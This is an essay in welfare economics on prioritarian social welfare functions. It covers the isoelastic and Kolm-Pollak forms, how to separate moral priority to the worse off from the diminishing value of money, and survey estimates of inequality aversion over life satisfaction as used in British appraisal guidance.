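Nebel keeps prioritarianism and rejects the rescaling test, arguing that it confuses changing the unit of welfare with actually multiplying everyone's welfare. Changing the unit, like writing 1 kilogram as 1,000 grams, should never change a ranking. Multiplying everyone's welfare might, because people's lives have changed. Economists confuse the two because they treat welfare as a bare number such as 5, whereas physicists treat mass as a quantity with a unit, such as 5 kilograms.

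In one of Nebel's examples, trees start at one metre and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two years, and Bob grows two trees for a year and nine months each. Bob's trees are taller on average, at 3.4 metres against 3. If every tree grew for twelve times as long, Ann's would be taller on average. The ranking reverses because the formula for height contains a constant, one year. That constant can also be written as twelve months, so nobody would conclude from the reversal that there is a natural unit of time.

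Adler's rescaling test also rules out some reasonable moral views. Someone might give priority to the worse off only below a decent standard of living, such as a welfare level of 50. They would prefer (45, 45) to (60, 30) but be indifferent between (90, 90) and (120, 60), where everyone is above the threshold. The test forbids this combination, even though the threshold explains the difference.

This seems a good answer to the argument about units. It removes the main reason for thinking that no prioritarian function other than Atkinson's could be right, though it doesn't show that Atkinson's function is wrong for people whose lives are all clearly worth living.

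### The Kolm–Pollak alternative

The best-known alternative is the Kolm–Pollak function,

g(u) = −e^(−βu),

which is, apart from a constant multiple, the one Mirrlees applied to utilities in his tax model. Because β applies to each extra unit of welfare and not to each extra one per cent, the equivalent γ at a welfare level of u is βu.

Adding 100 to everyone's welfare multiplies every term by the same number, so it can't change a ranking. A policymaker helps both Ann and Bob if β is above 0.48 per unit, and only Bob if it is below, wherever the zero of the welfare scale is set. Negative welfare isn't a problem either.

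But β must have a unit. A β of 0.2 per point on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 gives someone at 4 about 2.2 times as much weight as someone at 8. On a scale from 0 to 100, β must fall to 0.02 to keep the same weights. Leaving it at 0.2 would give the worse-off person nearly 3,000 times as much weight. Nebel accepts that having to posit such a constant may be a drawback, but considers it a poor reason to reject an otherwise attractive view.

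The two functions also protect people differently. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that if Ben can gain without limit at Ana's expense, a Kolm–Pollak judge never lets Ana lose more than (ln 2)/β, however well off she was at the start. When the function is applied to income, this limit doesn't protect anyone who starts with less than that amount, which they think may be a serious disadvantage. It is less worrying for welfare, which has no natural floor. With a β of 0.5 per point of satisfaction, Ana could lose at most 1.4 points, whether she started at 9 or at 3. Someone who wants stronger protection for people near the bottom may still prefer Atkinson's function.

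The Kolm–Pollak function makes the subtraction simpler. If satisfaction rises by b for each unit of log income, a one per cent rise in income adds b/100 points and lowers the weight on the person's welfare by βb per cent. Then ε = 1 + βb, and

β = (ε − 1) / b.

If ε is 1.5 and b is 0.7, β is 0.71 per point. The calculation doesn't require a zero point, and the result is the same at every income.

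But it still magnifies errors. Quadrupling a person's income adds about one point of satisfaction, so a survey that compares £10,000 with £40,000 tests how much priority people give across a gap of one point. Using the answer to compare people at 4 and 8 means extrapolating to a gap four times as large. If ε is 1.3 instead of 1.5, the weight on the person at 4 falls from about 17 times that on the person at 8 to less than 6 times.

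### Axioms that fix the split

In *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026) derive the same exponential function from axioms about fairness. They group people by their parents' income and measure each group's welfare by its average utility. One axiom means that adding the same amount to every group's welfare never changes the ranking of two societies. Together with the other axioms, this leads to the Kolm–Pollak function, or to a plain sum when the planner has no aversion to unequal opportunities.

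Under two further axioms, more income is better, and multiplying all incomes by the same factor, as a change of currency does, never changes a ranking. With the exponential function, adding a constant to all utilities leaves the ranking unchanged, but rescaling them can change it. Multiplying incomes must therefore only add a constant to utilities, and the logarithm is the only increasing function with that property. So when β is positive, utility must be logarithmic, and β is the only parameter left to choose.

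If each person counts as a separate group, as Wienand and colleagues' framework allows, ε is 1 + β, and an analyst can find β by subtracting 1. But this split rests on an assumption. Wienand and colleagues leave individuals' own preferences aside and derive the logarithm from the conditions they set for a consistent planner, without using evidence about how money affects people. If ρ is actually 1.3, subtracting 1 will count some of the diminishing value of money as a moral priority.

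The choice of β can change which cohort ranks higher. In the American data, people born in the 1950s and those born in the 1960s had almost the same average log income, but parental income made more difference in the later cohort. The 1960s cohort ranks above the 1950s cohort at low values of β and below it at high values.

### When the answer is negative

Estimates of inequality aversion over income (ε) from the leaky-bucket surveys are 0.2 to 0.3, and Okun's own answer implied about 0.4. Subtracting a utility curvature (ρ) of 1.3 gives a negative number in every case. With ε at 0.3, the difference is −1, and dividing it by k gives an inequality aversion over welfare (γ) of −10 if k is 0.1 and −2.5 if k is 0.4.

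The puzzle doesn't depend on k. If ρ is 1.3, an extra pound does 6 times as much good for someone on £10,000 as for someone on £40,000. A respondent whose ε is 0.3 counts it as only 1.5 times as valuable, so they must be giving each unit of the richer person's welfare 4 times as much weight. Hardly anyone would defend that view if asked directly.

A lower ρ would not remove the puzzle, because the gap stays negative at any ρ above 0.3, and even the studies of safety put ρ at 0.6 under the assumptions that give the highest figure. Respondents may *believe* that money does nearly as much good for the rich as for the poor, which would make their answers consistent. But Pirttilä and Uusitalo got these low values with a leaky-bucket question and values of 2 to 3 with choices between distributions. At a ρ of 1.3 and a k of 0.1, the leaky-bucket answers give a γ of about −10 and the distribution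 choices give a γ between 7 and 17. Neither people's beliefs about money nor their concern for the worse off should change that much with the wording of a question.

The type of respondent is not a likely explanation either. Amiel and colleagues got their low values from students, but Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite a 2021 survey by Venmans and Groom that also used students, had them choose between distributions, and found an average of 2.9.

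Respondents might think that richer people deserve their money, or that taking it from anyone is wrong. Suppose a respondent would otherwise have an ε of 1.3. When the richer person has ten times as much income, this respondent should accept a transfer if at least $50 of every $1,000 reaches the poorer person. To insist on $500 instead, they would have to count the richer person's loss ten times over. They would then also oppose transfers from anyone less than about six times as rich as the recipient, even if all the money arrived. Researchers can check for such views by asking about transfers in which no money is lost.

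Researchers could separate beliefs about desert from a dislike of taking by telling respondents that the incomes came from a lottery. This should affect the answers of people who think the rich have earned their money, but not those of people who object to taking as such. Costa-Font and Cowell find that people who credit success to effort care less about income inequality, which suggests that desert has some influence.

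Dislike of waste would show up differently, because someone who only dislikes waste would not object to a transfer that loses nothing. But to demand $500 in the same example, the respondent would have to regard each dollar lost in administration as 18 times as bad as a dollar taken from the richer person. More plausibly, people follow a rule of thumb that at least half the money should arrive. Researchers could test this by varying the income gap, since under any of the moral explanations the required share should fall as the gap widens.

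Some mixture of misunderstanding, objections to taking and this rule of thumb is a more plausible explanation than a public that favours the better off. Questions about distributions are biased in the opposite direction, because some people refuse to accept any loss to the poorest. Subtraction attributes everything in ε other than ρ to γ, so both biases look like moral views. When k is 0.1, a dislike of waste that lowers ε by 0.5 lowers γ by 5.

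Replacing negative estimates of γ with zero while keeping the positive ones would bias the average upwards. If everyone were a utilitarian and the standard error of γ were 1.4, as in the optimistic case above, about half of all estimates would be negative by chance, and replacing them with zeros would produce an average γ of about 0.6.

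## Asking people about welfare directly

Researchers can avoid subtraction by asking about gains in welfare instead of money. When a question compares an extra unit of welfare for someone badly off with an extra unit for someone well off, the answer doesn't depend on beliefs about how money affects welfare. Researchers therefore don't need ρ or k, and they avoid the errors that both introduce.

Two recent British surveys used this approach, with life satisfaction as the measure of welfare. The typical answers imply that a two-point gain near the bottom of the scale is worth about twice as much as one at the top in one survey, and about 60 times as much in the other.

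### Rating each step

Layard and Oparina surveyed 2,068 UK adults in August 2025 through the polling company YouGov. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then read about the distribution of scores in the population and the limits on public money for improving people's lives. The main question was how important it is to help someone move up by one point, depending on where that person starts. The survey set the value of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents used a dial to rate each of the seven higher steps from 0 to 100. The steps began at 2 because only about 1 per cent of people in official surveys report a lower score, and respondents might struggle to imagine such lives.

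| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

A utilitarian who thinks every point is the same amount of welfare would answer 100 for every step. The median respondent answered about 50 for the top step. Layard and Oparina illustrate the difference with two equally expensive policies, one that moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 in satisfaction and another that moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second produces more points of satisfaction, but with the median weights the first scores higher, 100,000 to 75,000.

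With these weights, the second policy would need to help more than 2,000 people to be the better choice. The survey did not ask whether respondents accept that exchange rate. Someone who sets the dial at 50 may only mean that a gain is moderately important, and might still deny that two gains at the top outweigh one at the bottom. A follow-up question that varied the number of people helped would show whether the ratings can be used as weights.

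### Turning the ratings into γ

If the social welfare function is isoelastic, the importance of a small gain at satisfaction level U is proportional to U^(−γ). Taking logarithms gives

ln(importance) = constant − γ ln U,

so γ is the slope, with its sign reversed, of a straight line through the logarithms of the answers. Two of the medians are enough for a rough estimate. Importance falls from 83 to 49 as the starting level rises from 3 to 9, so

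γ = ln(83/49) / ln(9/3) = 0.48.

Layard and Oparina fitted the line to all seven answers from every respondent and also got a γ of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. They used median regression, which limits the influence of extreme answers. At this γ, social welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of people's satisfaction scores.

The standard error is very small, but the estimate moves by much more than that when the analysis changes.

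| Analysis | γ | Value of the step from 2 to 3 relative to the step from 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Including the fixed step from 2 to 3 | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| Keeping answers of zero | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary regression, which fits means | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Leaving out the step from 2 to 3 seems right, because the researchers chose its value and it doesn't reflect anyone's views. Leaving out the zeros is harder to justify. The main analysis drops all 353 of them, about 2 per cent of the answers, because zero has no logarithm. Keeping them lowers the estimate of inequality aversion, although one might expect it to do the opposite, since someone who cares only about the very worst off would answer zero. This suggests that the zeros were not concentrated at the top of the scale.

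The regression also treats each one-point gain as if all of it happened at the starting level. Using the midpoint of each gain instead raises the two-median estimate from 0.48 to about 0.53.

Like any γ, this one depends on where welfare is zero. If a life at 2 has zero welfare, the same two medians give a γ of 0.27. The Kolm–Pollak function doesn't depend on the zero point, and it fits the seven freely chosen medians slightly better, with a β of about 0.1 per point. Consistent with this, Layard and Oparina noticed that their power function tends to overestimate the weights at the top. With a β of 0.1, a point for someone at 4 counts about 1.5 times as much as a point for someone at 8, compared with 17 times when β came from subtraction with an ε of 1.5.

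### People who found the question unclear

After the ratings, respondents said whether the questions had made sense to them. γ was −0.10 among the 21 per cent who said they had made no sense at all, compared with 0.61 among the 27 per cent who said they had made complete sense and 0.68 among those who gave the next-highest answer. Answers about the task's difficulty showed a similar pattern, with γ at −0.09 among people who found it very difficult and between 0.5 and 0.65 among those who found it fairly manageable or easy.

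People who struggled with the questions tended to give every step the same value. Layard and Oparina conclude that the estimate of 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality, and that 0.6 to 0.7 seems reasonable for people who understood the task. With ordinary regression, γ reaches 0.98 among those who found the questions completely clear, which makes the bottom step worth 4.4 times the top one.

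A convinced utilitarian, however, would also give every step the same value, and might say the questions made no sense because they ask seven times how much a point matters. Dropping everyone who said this could therefore remove some utilitarians along with the confused respondents. A short comprehension test before the ratings would separate the two groups better than asking people afterwards whether the questions made sense.

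Inequality aversion also varied with respondents' own satisfaction and income. γ was 0.53 among people who scored their own satisfaction at 7, 0.24 among those at 9 and 0.14 among those at 10. People at 10 may know from experience that the top steps of the scale are worth having, in which case their answers reflect a belief about how much welfare those steps contain. Simple self-interest can't explain their answers, since they can't gain another point. Richer respondents were slightly more averse to inequality than poorer ones, at 0.54 for household incomes of £60,000 or more and 0.44 for those below £20,000. In surveys about income, richer people are usually less averse.

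### Gambling with whole lives

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used gambles instead of ratings. They described five imaginary people to 300 UK adults. The best-off person loves a well-paid job, has a close family and plays sport almost every day. The worst-off person is too ill to work, always lonely and often unable to pay the bills. Participants' median ratings of the five lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

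In the personal gambles, participants imagined a medical decision in which they could have one of the lives for certain, or take a chance on the next better one at the risk of ending up with the next worse one. The risk started at one in two and fell each time they refused, to one in five, one in ten, one in a hundred and so on down to one in a million. In the societal gambles, they imagined being a policymaker who had to choose between giving everyone the same life and a policy that would make some people better off and others worse off. The policy would affect them too, but they did not know how.

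Someone who is indifferent when the risk is p must think the possible loss matters (1 − p)/p times as much as the possible gain. At a risk of one in five, this loss ratio is 4. The median loss ratio was 2.2 for personal choices and 4.0 for societal ones, excluding gambles in which the worst outcome was death. About 79 per cent of participants were averse to personal risk and 87 per cent to inequality between other people, and 73 per cent were more cautious for society than for themselves. None of this was related to their politics. When death was a possible outcome, the median societal ratio was 30.6.

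These ratios are less exact than they look. A participant who refused the gamble at one in two and accepted it at one in five got a ratio of 2.2, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 4. Even a risk-neutral participant has no reason to prefer the gamble at one in two, and would score 2.2 if they chose the safe option.

To compare these results with the ratings, suppose that the loss ratio is 4.0 at every level and that moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100. Then moving them from 4 to 6 is worth 25, from 6 to 8 about 6, and from 8 to 10 less than 2. In Layard and Oparina's ratings, the median for that last gain is 54. They report that other ways of combining the gambling data give about 7 and 13 for the same gain. With the isoelastic function, the gambles imply a γ between about 1.8 and 3.5, compared with 0.48 from the ratings.

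### Why gambles give higher figures

The chain of gambles magnifies any bias. A participant might value every point equally but mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, as many people do. If they count each loss double, the three links in the chain make the gain from 2 to 4 appear worth eight times the gain from 8 to 10. The ratings involve no losses because everyone in them moves up.

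People also tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. Cooper and colleagues corrected for this using data from an experiment. The typical person's weighting in that experiment, extended to much smaller risks, would treat a one-in-a-million chance as one in 500. The researchers tested how the correction changed the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, participants would consider as good as the actual UK distribution, which has a mean of 7.45. This level was 0.5 to 1.8 points below the mean without the correction, depending on which gambles they used and how they combined people's answers, and 0.3 to 0.7 points below with it. The gap was under 0.4 points when they used the weighting of the most extreme person in the experiment. No study has measured this weighting for risks below one in a hundred, so the correction is partly guesswork.

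For comparison, a γ of 0.48 implies a sacrifice of about 0.35 points for the scores in Layard and Oparina's sample. It would imply a smaller sacrifice for the national data that Cooper and colleagues used, in which far fewer people score 4 or below. The correction only partly resolves the disagreement.

The answer formats also bias responses in opposite directions. On a dial marked from "not at all important" to "very important", setting someone's improvement at 2 feels harsh, even to a person who would accept the odds that imply that rating. In the gambles, people can keep refusing until the risk is one in a million. In income surveys too, Layard and Oparina find that indirect methods give higher figures than direct ones.

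Participants may also have taken more care to avoid a bad life because they could picture it. A lonely person who is too ill to work is easier to imagine than an abstract "level 2". Cooper and colleagues showed some participants the descriptions during the gambles and others only the satisfaction scores they had assigned to those lives. They found no systematic difference, but the second group had already read the descriptions.

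### How much welfare is in a point?

Both surveys keep money out of the question, but neither fully isolates γ. If the step from 2 to 3 contains more welfare than the step from 9 to 10, a utilitarian will give it more weight. The problem with income returns one level up, with satisfaction scores in place of pounds, and the same formula applies:

measured aversion = curvature of welfare + (elasticity of welfare × γ).

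The curvature corresponds to ρ, and the elasticity to k. If every point on the scale represents the same amount of welfare and zero on the scale means zero welfare, the curvature is 0, the elasticity is 1, and the measured figure is γ.

Suppose instead that welfare is the square root of the satisfaction score. Both quantities are then 0.5, and a measured aversion of 0.48 gives a γ of −0.04, so the median respondent is a utilitarian. Layard and Oparina's sum of square roots is total welfare in this case.

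The error could also go the other way. The unexplained changes in Germans' satisfaction might suggest that each step up the scale adds 15 per cent more welfare than the one below. If so, someone who gives the top steps half the weight is discounting welfare more steeply than the ratings imply, and γ is about 0.9.

Layard and Oparina assume that the points on the scale are equally spaced, and cite the evidence on repeated answers. Cooper and colleagues reply that people can perceive the points as evenly spaced even if the steps between them differ in utility. They cite two studies that used time trade-offs, in which people say how much length of life they would give up for a better life. This method avoids small probabilities. A 2018 study of life satisfaction by Tessa Peasgood and others found that each step added slightly less utility towards the top of the scale. A 2023 study of a health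 and wellbeing scale found a larger decline. If these results are right, part of the 0.48 reflects differences in how much welfare each step adds.

How to interpret the survey, though, depends on what respondents believed. Layard and Oparina told them to use their "own understanding of what each level represents", so they could think of the step from 2 to 3 as a bigger improvement. Asking respondents how much better each step would make a person's life, before asking how important that step is, would separate this belief from their moral view.

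### Comparing personal and societal gambles

Comparing the two kinds of gamble offers a way to cancel out how much welfare each step is worth. *Biases in choices about fairness* notes that Harsanyi thought people should choose about fairness as they would about risk. On that view, a utilitarian should make the same choice in both kinds of gamble, however unequal the steps are. Any extra caution in the societal gambles may therefore reflect γ.

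Dividing one ratio by the other gives 4.0/2.2, or about 1.8 per link in the chain. Over three links, the priority on welfare is 6 times as great for a gain from 2 to 4 as for a gain from 8 to 10. The rest of the 64-fold difference, a factor of nearly 11, also appears in people's choices for themselves. This calculation does not require gambles to measure welfare correctly. If the personal ratio reflects a dislike of risk or losses, dividing by it also removes that dislike, provided people have the same attitude in both choices.

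The probability correction for the typical person reduces the two ratios to about 1.5 and 2.0. The remaining priority is then a factor of 2.4.

| Method | Value of a gain from 2 to 4 relative to a gain from 8 to 10 | γ if points are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Societal gambles | 64 | 3.5 |
| Societal gambles, divided by personal gambles | 6 | 1.6 |
| The same, with both corrected for small probabilities | 2.4 | 0.8 |
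| Importance ratings (Layard and Oparina) | 1.8 | 0.5 |

These figures are rough, because they divide the median of one set of answers by the median of another. But the last two rows are close enough to suggest that most of the disagreement between the surveys comes from attitudes to risk, and that the two groups of respondents had fairly similar moral views. A γ of 0.8 is also fairly close to the 0.6 to 0.7 found among people who understood the ratings task.

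The gap between personal and societal gambles could reflect more than γ. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful with others because they don't know what others would want, or because they have learned from experience to allow for unexpected harm. They think the gap might disappear if people decided together. A policymaker also has to make some people worse off to help others, and someone may object to that whatever weight they give to welfare. Any of these reasons would mean that the true γ is smaller than the gap implies.

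### Treating welfare like money

A more basic worry is that people may not be able to think about units of welfare at all. In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, Greene and Baron (2001) ran two studies in which people judged how desirable distributions of money or years of life were. As expected, an extra unit mattered less to them when it went to someone who already had a lot. They also rated the utility of each individual's outcome, and these ratings too rose more slowly at high amounts. When they then judged distributions described only by utility ratings, they discounted high ratings about as steeply as they had discounted money and years.

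Greene and Baron call this an overextension of a sensible rule. People learn that each additional amount of a good thing matters less, and they apply the rule to utility, which already accounts for diminishing returns. In one experiment, people were averse to risk over utility ratings, as they were over money. On this view, some of the intuitive appeal of giving priority to the worse off comes from counting diminishing returns twice.

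A consistent prioritarian should not produce quite this pattern. Suppose someone's utility ratings have a curvature of 0.5 over money, and they also discount the ratings with a γ of 0.5. By the formula for isoelastic functions, their ε for money should be 0.75. If their ε is only 0.5, the curvature of their utility ratings fully explains their judgement of money, without any moral priority. They seem to give priority to the worse off only when they see utility ratings instead of amounts of money.

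A prioritarian can reply that the theory recommends discounting high levels of welfare, so the fact that people do it doesn't show that they are confused. The ratings may also have been unevenly spaced. If people used the top of the rating scale loosely, they had good reason to give less weight to points there. The inconsistency between the two kinds of judgement is better evidence of error than the discounting alone, but finding it requires comparing curvatures measured on different scales.

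No one appears to have published a direct replication. In 2024, Caviola and Greene's *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* repeated the suggestion that intuitions favouring prioritarianism may come from confusing utility with wealth, citing the 2001 paper. The British surveys confirm that people discount points of satisfaction, but they did not ask the same people about money, so they can't show whether the discounting is a mistake.

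In Layard and Oparina's data, people who found the questions clear discounted more than those who didn't, which is evidence against simple confusion as the cause of the discounting. Better-educated respondents were also more likely to find the questions clear. This evidence isn't conclusive, because someone can feel certain they understand a question and still treat welfare like money. A better test would be to show people their own answers about money, utility and distributions of utility side by side, point out any inconsistency, and see which answer they change.

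### Predicting the income estimates

A direct estimate of γ also makes it possible to run the formula forwards and predict the ε that surveys about income should find. The curvature ρ is about 1.3 according to Layard and colleagues. In their British data, satisfaction rises by 0.53 points for each unit of log income, and its mean is 6.8, so k is 0.53/6.8, or 0.078. With Layard and Oparina's γ,

ε = 1.3 + 0.078 × 0.48 = 1.34.

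Following the same Britons over time gives a slope of only 0.18, which lowers k to 0.03 and ε to 1.31. Correcting ρ to 1.2, to account for compression of the scale, lowers the first figure to 1.24.

This prediction requires only the effect of income on satisfaction scores and the weight people give to a gain at each score, so it does not depend on how much welfare a point represents. It also hardly depends on where the zero is set, because moving the zero up raises k and lowers γ, and these changes nearly offset each other.

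The result falls in the lower part of the range from choices between societies, about 1 to above 3, and far above the leaky-bucket estimates, which are below 0.5. A person with a γ of 0.48 who believes that ρ is 1.3 should have an ε of 1.34 and accept much larger leaks than the leaky-bucket surveys found, so the similarity Layard and Oparina note between their 0.48 and the leaky-bucket figures is misleading.

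No plausible γ makes the prediction match either extreme. To reach the Ontario survey's mean of 3.27, γ would have to be about 25, whereas even someone who gave the top step 1 out of 100 on Layard and Oparina's dial would have a γ of only about 3. To reach 0.3, γ would have to be about −13, an overwhelming preference for people who are already satisfied with their lives. The extremes must come from something else, such as the wording of the questions or mistaken beliefs about what money does for people.

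The check is much less useful for choosing between the direct estimates of γ, as the table shows.

| γ | Source | Predicted ε | Largest acceptable leak from £40,000 to £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A utilitarian | 1.30 | 84% |
| 0.48 | Importance ratings, all respondents | 1.34 | 84% |
| 0.98 | Importance ratings, ordinary regression, those who found the questions completely clear | 1.38 | 85% |
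| 3.5 | Societal gambles, uncorrected | 1.57 | 89% |

Researchers using an income survey could distinguish the first row from the last only if they measured the acceptable leak to within a few percentage points and knew ρ almost exactly.

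## What happens when an income estimate is applied to welfare

Estimates of ε are much easier to find than estimates of γ. An analyst who is adding up welfare scores and wants to give some priority to the worse off may therefore use an estimate of ε from the income literature as γ. The formula ε = ρ + kγ shows how large the mistake is.

### The size and direction of the error

Subtracting the true γ from the figure the analyst uses gives

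ε − γ = ρ + kγ − γ = ρ − (1 − k)γ.

The ρ term raises the income estimate relative to γ, because it adds the diminishing value of money to the judge's moral priority for the worse off. When k is below 1, the other term lowers the estimate, because only a fraction of γ shows up in judgements about income. The two effects cancel when γ equals ρ/(1 − k). Applying the estimate to welfare overstates the judge's concern for the worse off when γ is below that level and understates it when γ is above. For people just above the zero of welfare, where k is more than 1, it always overstates that concern.

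In the isoelastic case with ρ below 1, k is 1 − ρ and the error is ρ(1 − γ). Because ε is a weighted average of 1 and γ, applying ε to welfare moves every judge's inequality aversion towards 1. If ρ is 0.5, a judge with a γ of 0.2 is assigned 0.6, and a judge with a γ of 3 is assigned 2.

Most estimates of ρ are above 1. With ρ = 1.3 and k = 0.1, the table shows how much a point of welfare counts for someone at a welfare level of 4 compared with someone at 8.

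| True γ | ε | Error if ε replaces γ | Weight at 4 relative to 8, with the true γ | The same weight, with ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | +1.30 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | +0.85 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.40 | +0.40 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 1.65 | −1.85 | 11 | 3.1 |

The income estimate overstates aversion to welfare inequality most for a utilitarian, whose true γ is zero, so the entire estimate is error. For a judge with a very high γ, the estimate can be too low by an even larger amount, but that judge does want to give some priority to the worse off.

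Reuse also hides most of the moral disagreement. The true weights in the table run from 1 to 11, but after reuse they run only from 2.5 to 3.1, because ρ makes up nearly all of each ε. If researchers revised ρ upwards and the analyst updated ε to match, the analysis would give more priority to people with low welfare, even though nobody's moral views had changed.

You can't tell from the size of a published figure whether it includes any γ. HM Treasury lists 1.5 among plausible values for the elasticity of marginal utility, and even that figure is meant to be pure ρ. Layard and Oparina note that when economists estimate a social welfare function over incomes, they typically attribute its curvature to the diminishing value of money, which makes the underlying function utilitarian. Anyone who interprets an income estimate this way should take γ to be zero.

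### A choice between two people

Suppose a budget will pay for one of two projects. One would lift a person from 4 to 5 on a welfare scale from 0 to 10, and the other would lift a different person from 8 to 10. With the isoelastic function, the social value of raising someone from a to b is

(b^(1 − γ) − a^(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ).

The results for the γ of 0.48 from the British ratings survey, and for an ε of 1.5 reused as γ, are as follows.

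| Value used as γ | From 4 to 5 | From 8 to 10 | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.70 | From 8 to 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.106 | 0.075 | From 4 to 5 |

The same person could have a γ of 0.48 and an ε of 1.5 if ρ is about 1.46 and k is 0.078, the figure from British satisfaction data. An analyst who applied this person's ε to welfare would choose the project that this person thinks is worse.

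The choice between the two projects changes when γ is exactly 1. Each project raises one person's welfare by 25 per cent, and at γ = 1 the isoelastic function is the logarithm, which values equal percentage gains equally. A γ below 1 favours the larger gain, and a γ above 1 favours the gain to the worse-off person. Every ε above 1 therefore favours the worse-off person when it is used as γ, including the 1.30 of a utilitarian who believes that ρ is 1.3. Using that utilitarian's ε would give up a gain of two points of welfare for a gain of one.

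When ρ is below 1 in the isoelastic case, using ε in place of γ can't reverse this choice, because ε exceeds 1 only if γ already does. It can still reverse similar choices. Suppose the better-off person would rise only to 9.5, and the judge has a ρ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.48. The judge values the gain from 8 to 9.5 at 0.53 and the gain from 4 to 5 at 0.49. Replacing γ with the judge's ε of 0.74 changes these values to 0.30 and 0.33, which favors the project that raises the worse-off person from 4 to 5.

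Reusing an income estimate can also lead to the right decision. A judge whose γ is 2 prefers to help the person at 4, and so does an analyst using 1.5. A leaky-bucket estimate of 0.3 leads to the same decision as 0.48, but only by luck, because attitudes to waste and taxation probably lowered the estimate.

### Counting the value of money twice

Welfare scores already reflect how much good money does. In the American survey where satisfaction rises by 0.7 points for each unit of log income, an extra £1,000 adds about 0.067 points for someone on £10,000 and 0.017 points for someone on £40,000. The richer person gains less because money has diminishing value. An analyst who weights these points with an ε from the income literature discounts the richer person's gain a second time. If the scale is evenly spaced, only a moral view could justify giving a point at 8 less weight than a point at 4,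 and the ρ component of ε is not a moral view.

The mistake is easy to miss because it hardly changes decisions about money. For a utilitarian with a ρ of 1.3 and a k of 0.1, applying an ε of 1.3 to welfare raises the overall aversion to income inequality from 1.3 to 1.43 (1.3 + 0.1 × 1.3). The largest acceptable leak in a transfer from someone on £40,000 to someone on £10,000 rises from 84 to 86 per cent. An analyst who tested the new weights on familiar taxes and grants would probably notice nothing odd.

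The effect is much larger between people at 4 and 8, where a point now counts 2.5 times as much for the worse-off person. At the American slope, one person would need about 300 times the other's income to be four points more satisfied, so most gaps of that size must come from other things, such as illness or loneliness. Projects measured in welfare are likely to address those problems.

### Points and pounds in British guidance

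British official guidance sets ρ to 1.3 for income but, in effect, sets γ to 0 for welfare. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* uses the 1.3 in its income weights and defines the WELLBY, or wellbeing year, as one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* values each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), a technical review that is not itself government policy, notes that under this approach a gain has the same value whether the person starts with low or high wellbeing.

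An analyst could still apply an income weight to a welfare gain by mistake. The Green Book says that distributional weighting gives more value to "monetisable benefits" for poorer households, although its formula applies the weight to changes in income. In an example from the wellbeing guidance, a policy raises satisfaction by 0.2 points, which is worth £2,600 per person per year. If the people it helps have half the median income, their weight is 2.46, and an analyst who applied it would report about £6,400. But the £2,600 comes from converting 0.2 points into pounds at the same rate for everyone, so the participants' low incomes did not reduce it and no correction is needed.

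A weight would make sense if the £2,600 were the amount the participants were willing to pay. Poorer people will usually pay less for the same benefit because each pound matters more to them, and Acland and Greenberg's utility-weights correct for this. *Cost benefit analysis and distributional weights* points out that analysts who value each person's safety at what that person would pay, without a correction, will recommend putting hazardous sites in poorer neighbourhoods. An analyst therefore has to know how the figure in pounds was calculated before applying a weight.

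The discussion paper also considered using the logarithm of income to convert satisfaction into money. Under that method, a loss of 0.7 points for one person costs more than a loss of 0.1 points for each of seven people, although the total loss of satisfaction is the same. If everyone has an income of £30,000 and satisfaction rises by 1.7 points per unit of log income, compensating the one person takes about £15,300, while compensating all seven takes £12,700. The single loss costs more only because each further pound of compensation adds less satisfaction, so the diminishing marginal utility of income affects a comparison of welfare. The paper warned that such values might not match the government's aims or society's preferences, and recommended the constant value.

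### When the income figure is enough

An analyst who only has to rank distributions of money among people who are otherwise alike doesn't need to separate ρ from γ. For example, ε is enough to rank two tax schedules for households of the same size, with similar health and working hours, because it already combines ρ and γ. Splitting ε and recombining the parts would at best give the same ranking, and errors in ρ and k could make the ranking worse.

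Hammitt considers two ways of choosing weights reasonable. The analyst can directly judge the social value of extra income at different income levels, or can separately judge how income affects wellbeing and how much it matters to improve the wellbeing of people at different levels.

Even when it is applied only to money, a directly judged ε can go out of date. As Kaplow argues, a judgement that combines facts and values becomes doubtful when new evidence about the facts arrives. If better studies lowered a judge's estimate of ρ from 1.3 to 1.1, and k stayed the same, the judge's ε should fall by 0.2. Someone who had never separated out ρ would not know how to revise ε.

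The condition that people are alike in other respects is also a strong one. Adler and Treich say that a utility function of consumption alone assumes people have the same preferences and the same amounts of everything else that matters to them. They say this assumption is certainly false, but accept it as a simplification that makes models easier to handle.

Analysts can express some differences between people as differences in income. The Green Book tells analysts to adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children before applying weights, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same money. The same approach works for any need that people meet by spending money. If a wheelchair user on £20,000 has to spend £5,000 a year on equipment that other people don't need, an analyst could treat the income as £15,000. Pain and loneliness are harder to convert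 into income. An analyst can try to work out how much income would make up for them, but as Adler and Treich note, using one adjustment for everybody means assuming that everybody would make the same trade-off.

### Health, time and differing needs

Two people may both have £20,000 a year while one is chronically ill and at 4 on the welfare scale and the other is healthy and at 8. Because their incomes are equal, any ε assigns the same value to an extra pound for either of them. Judging by welfare requires asking how much good the pound would do each of them and how much priority each should have.

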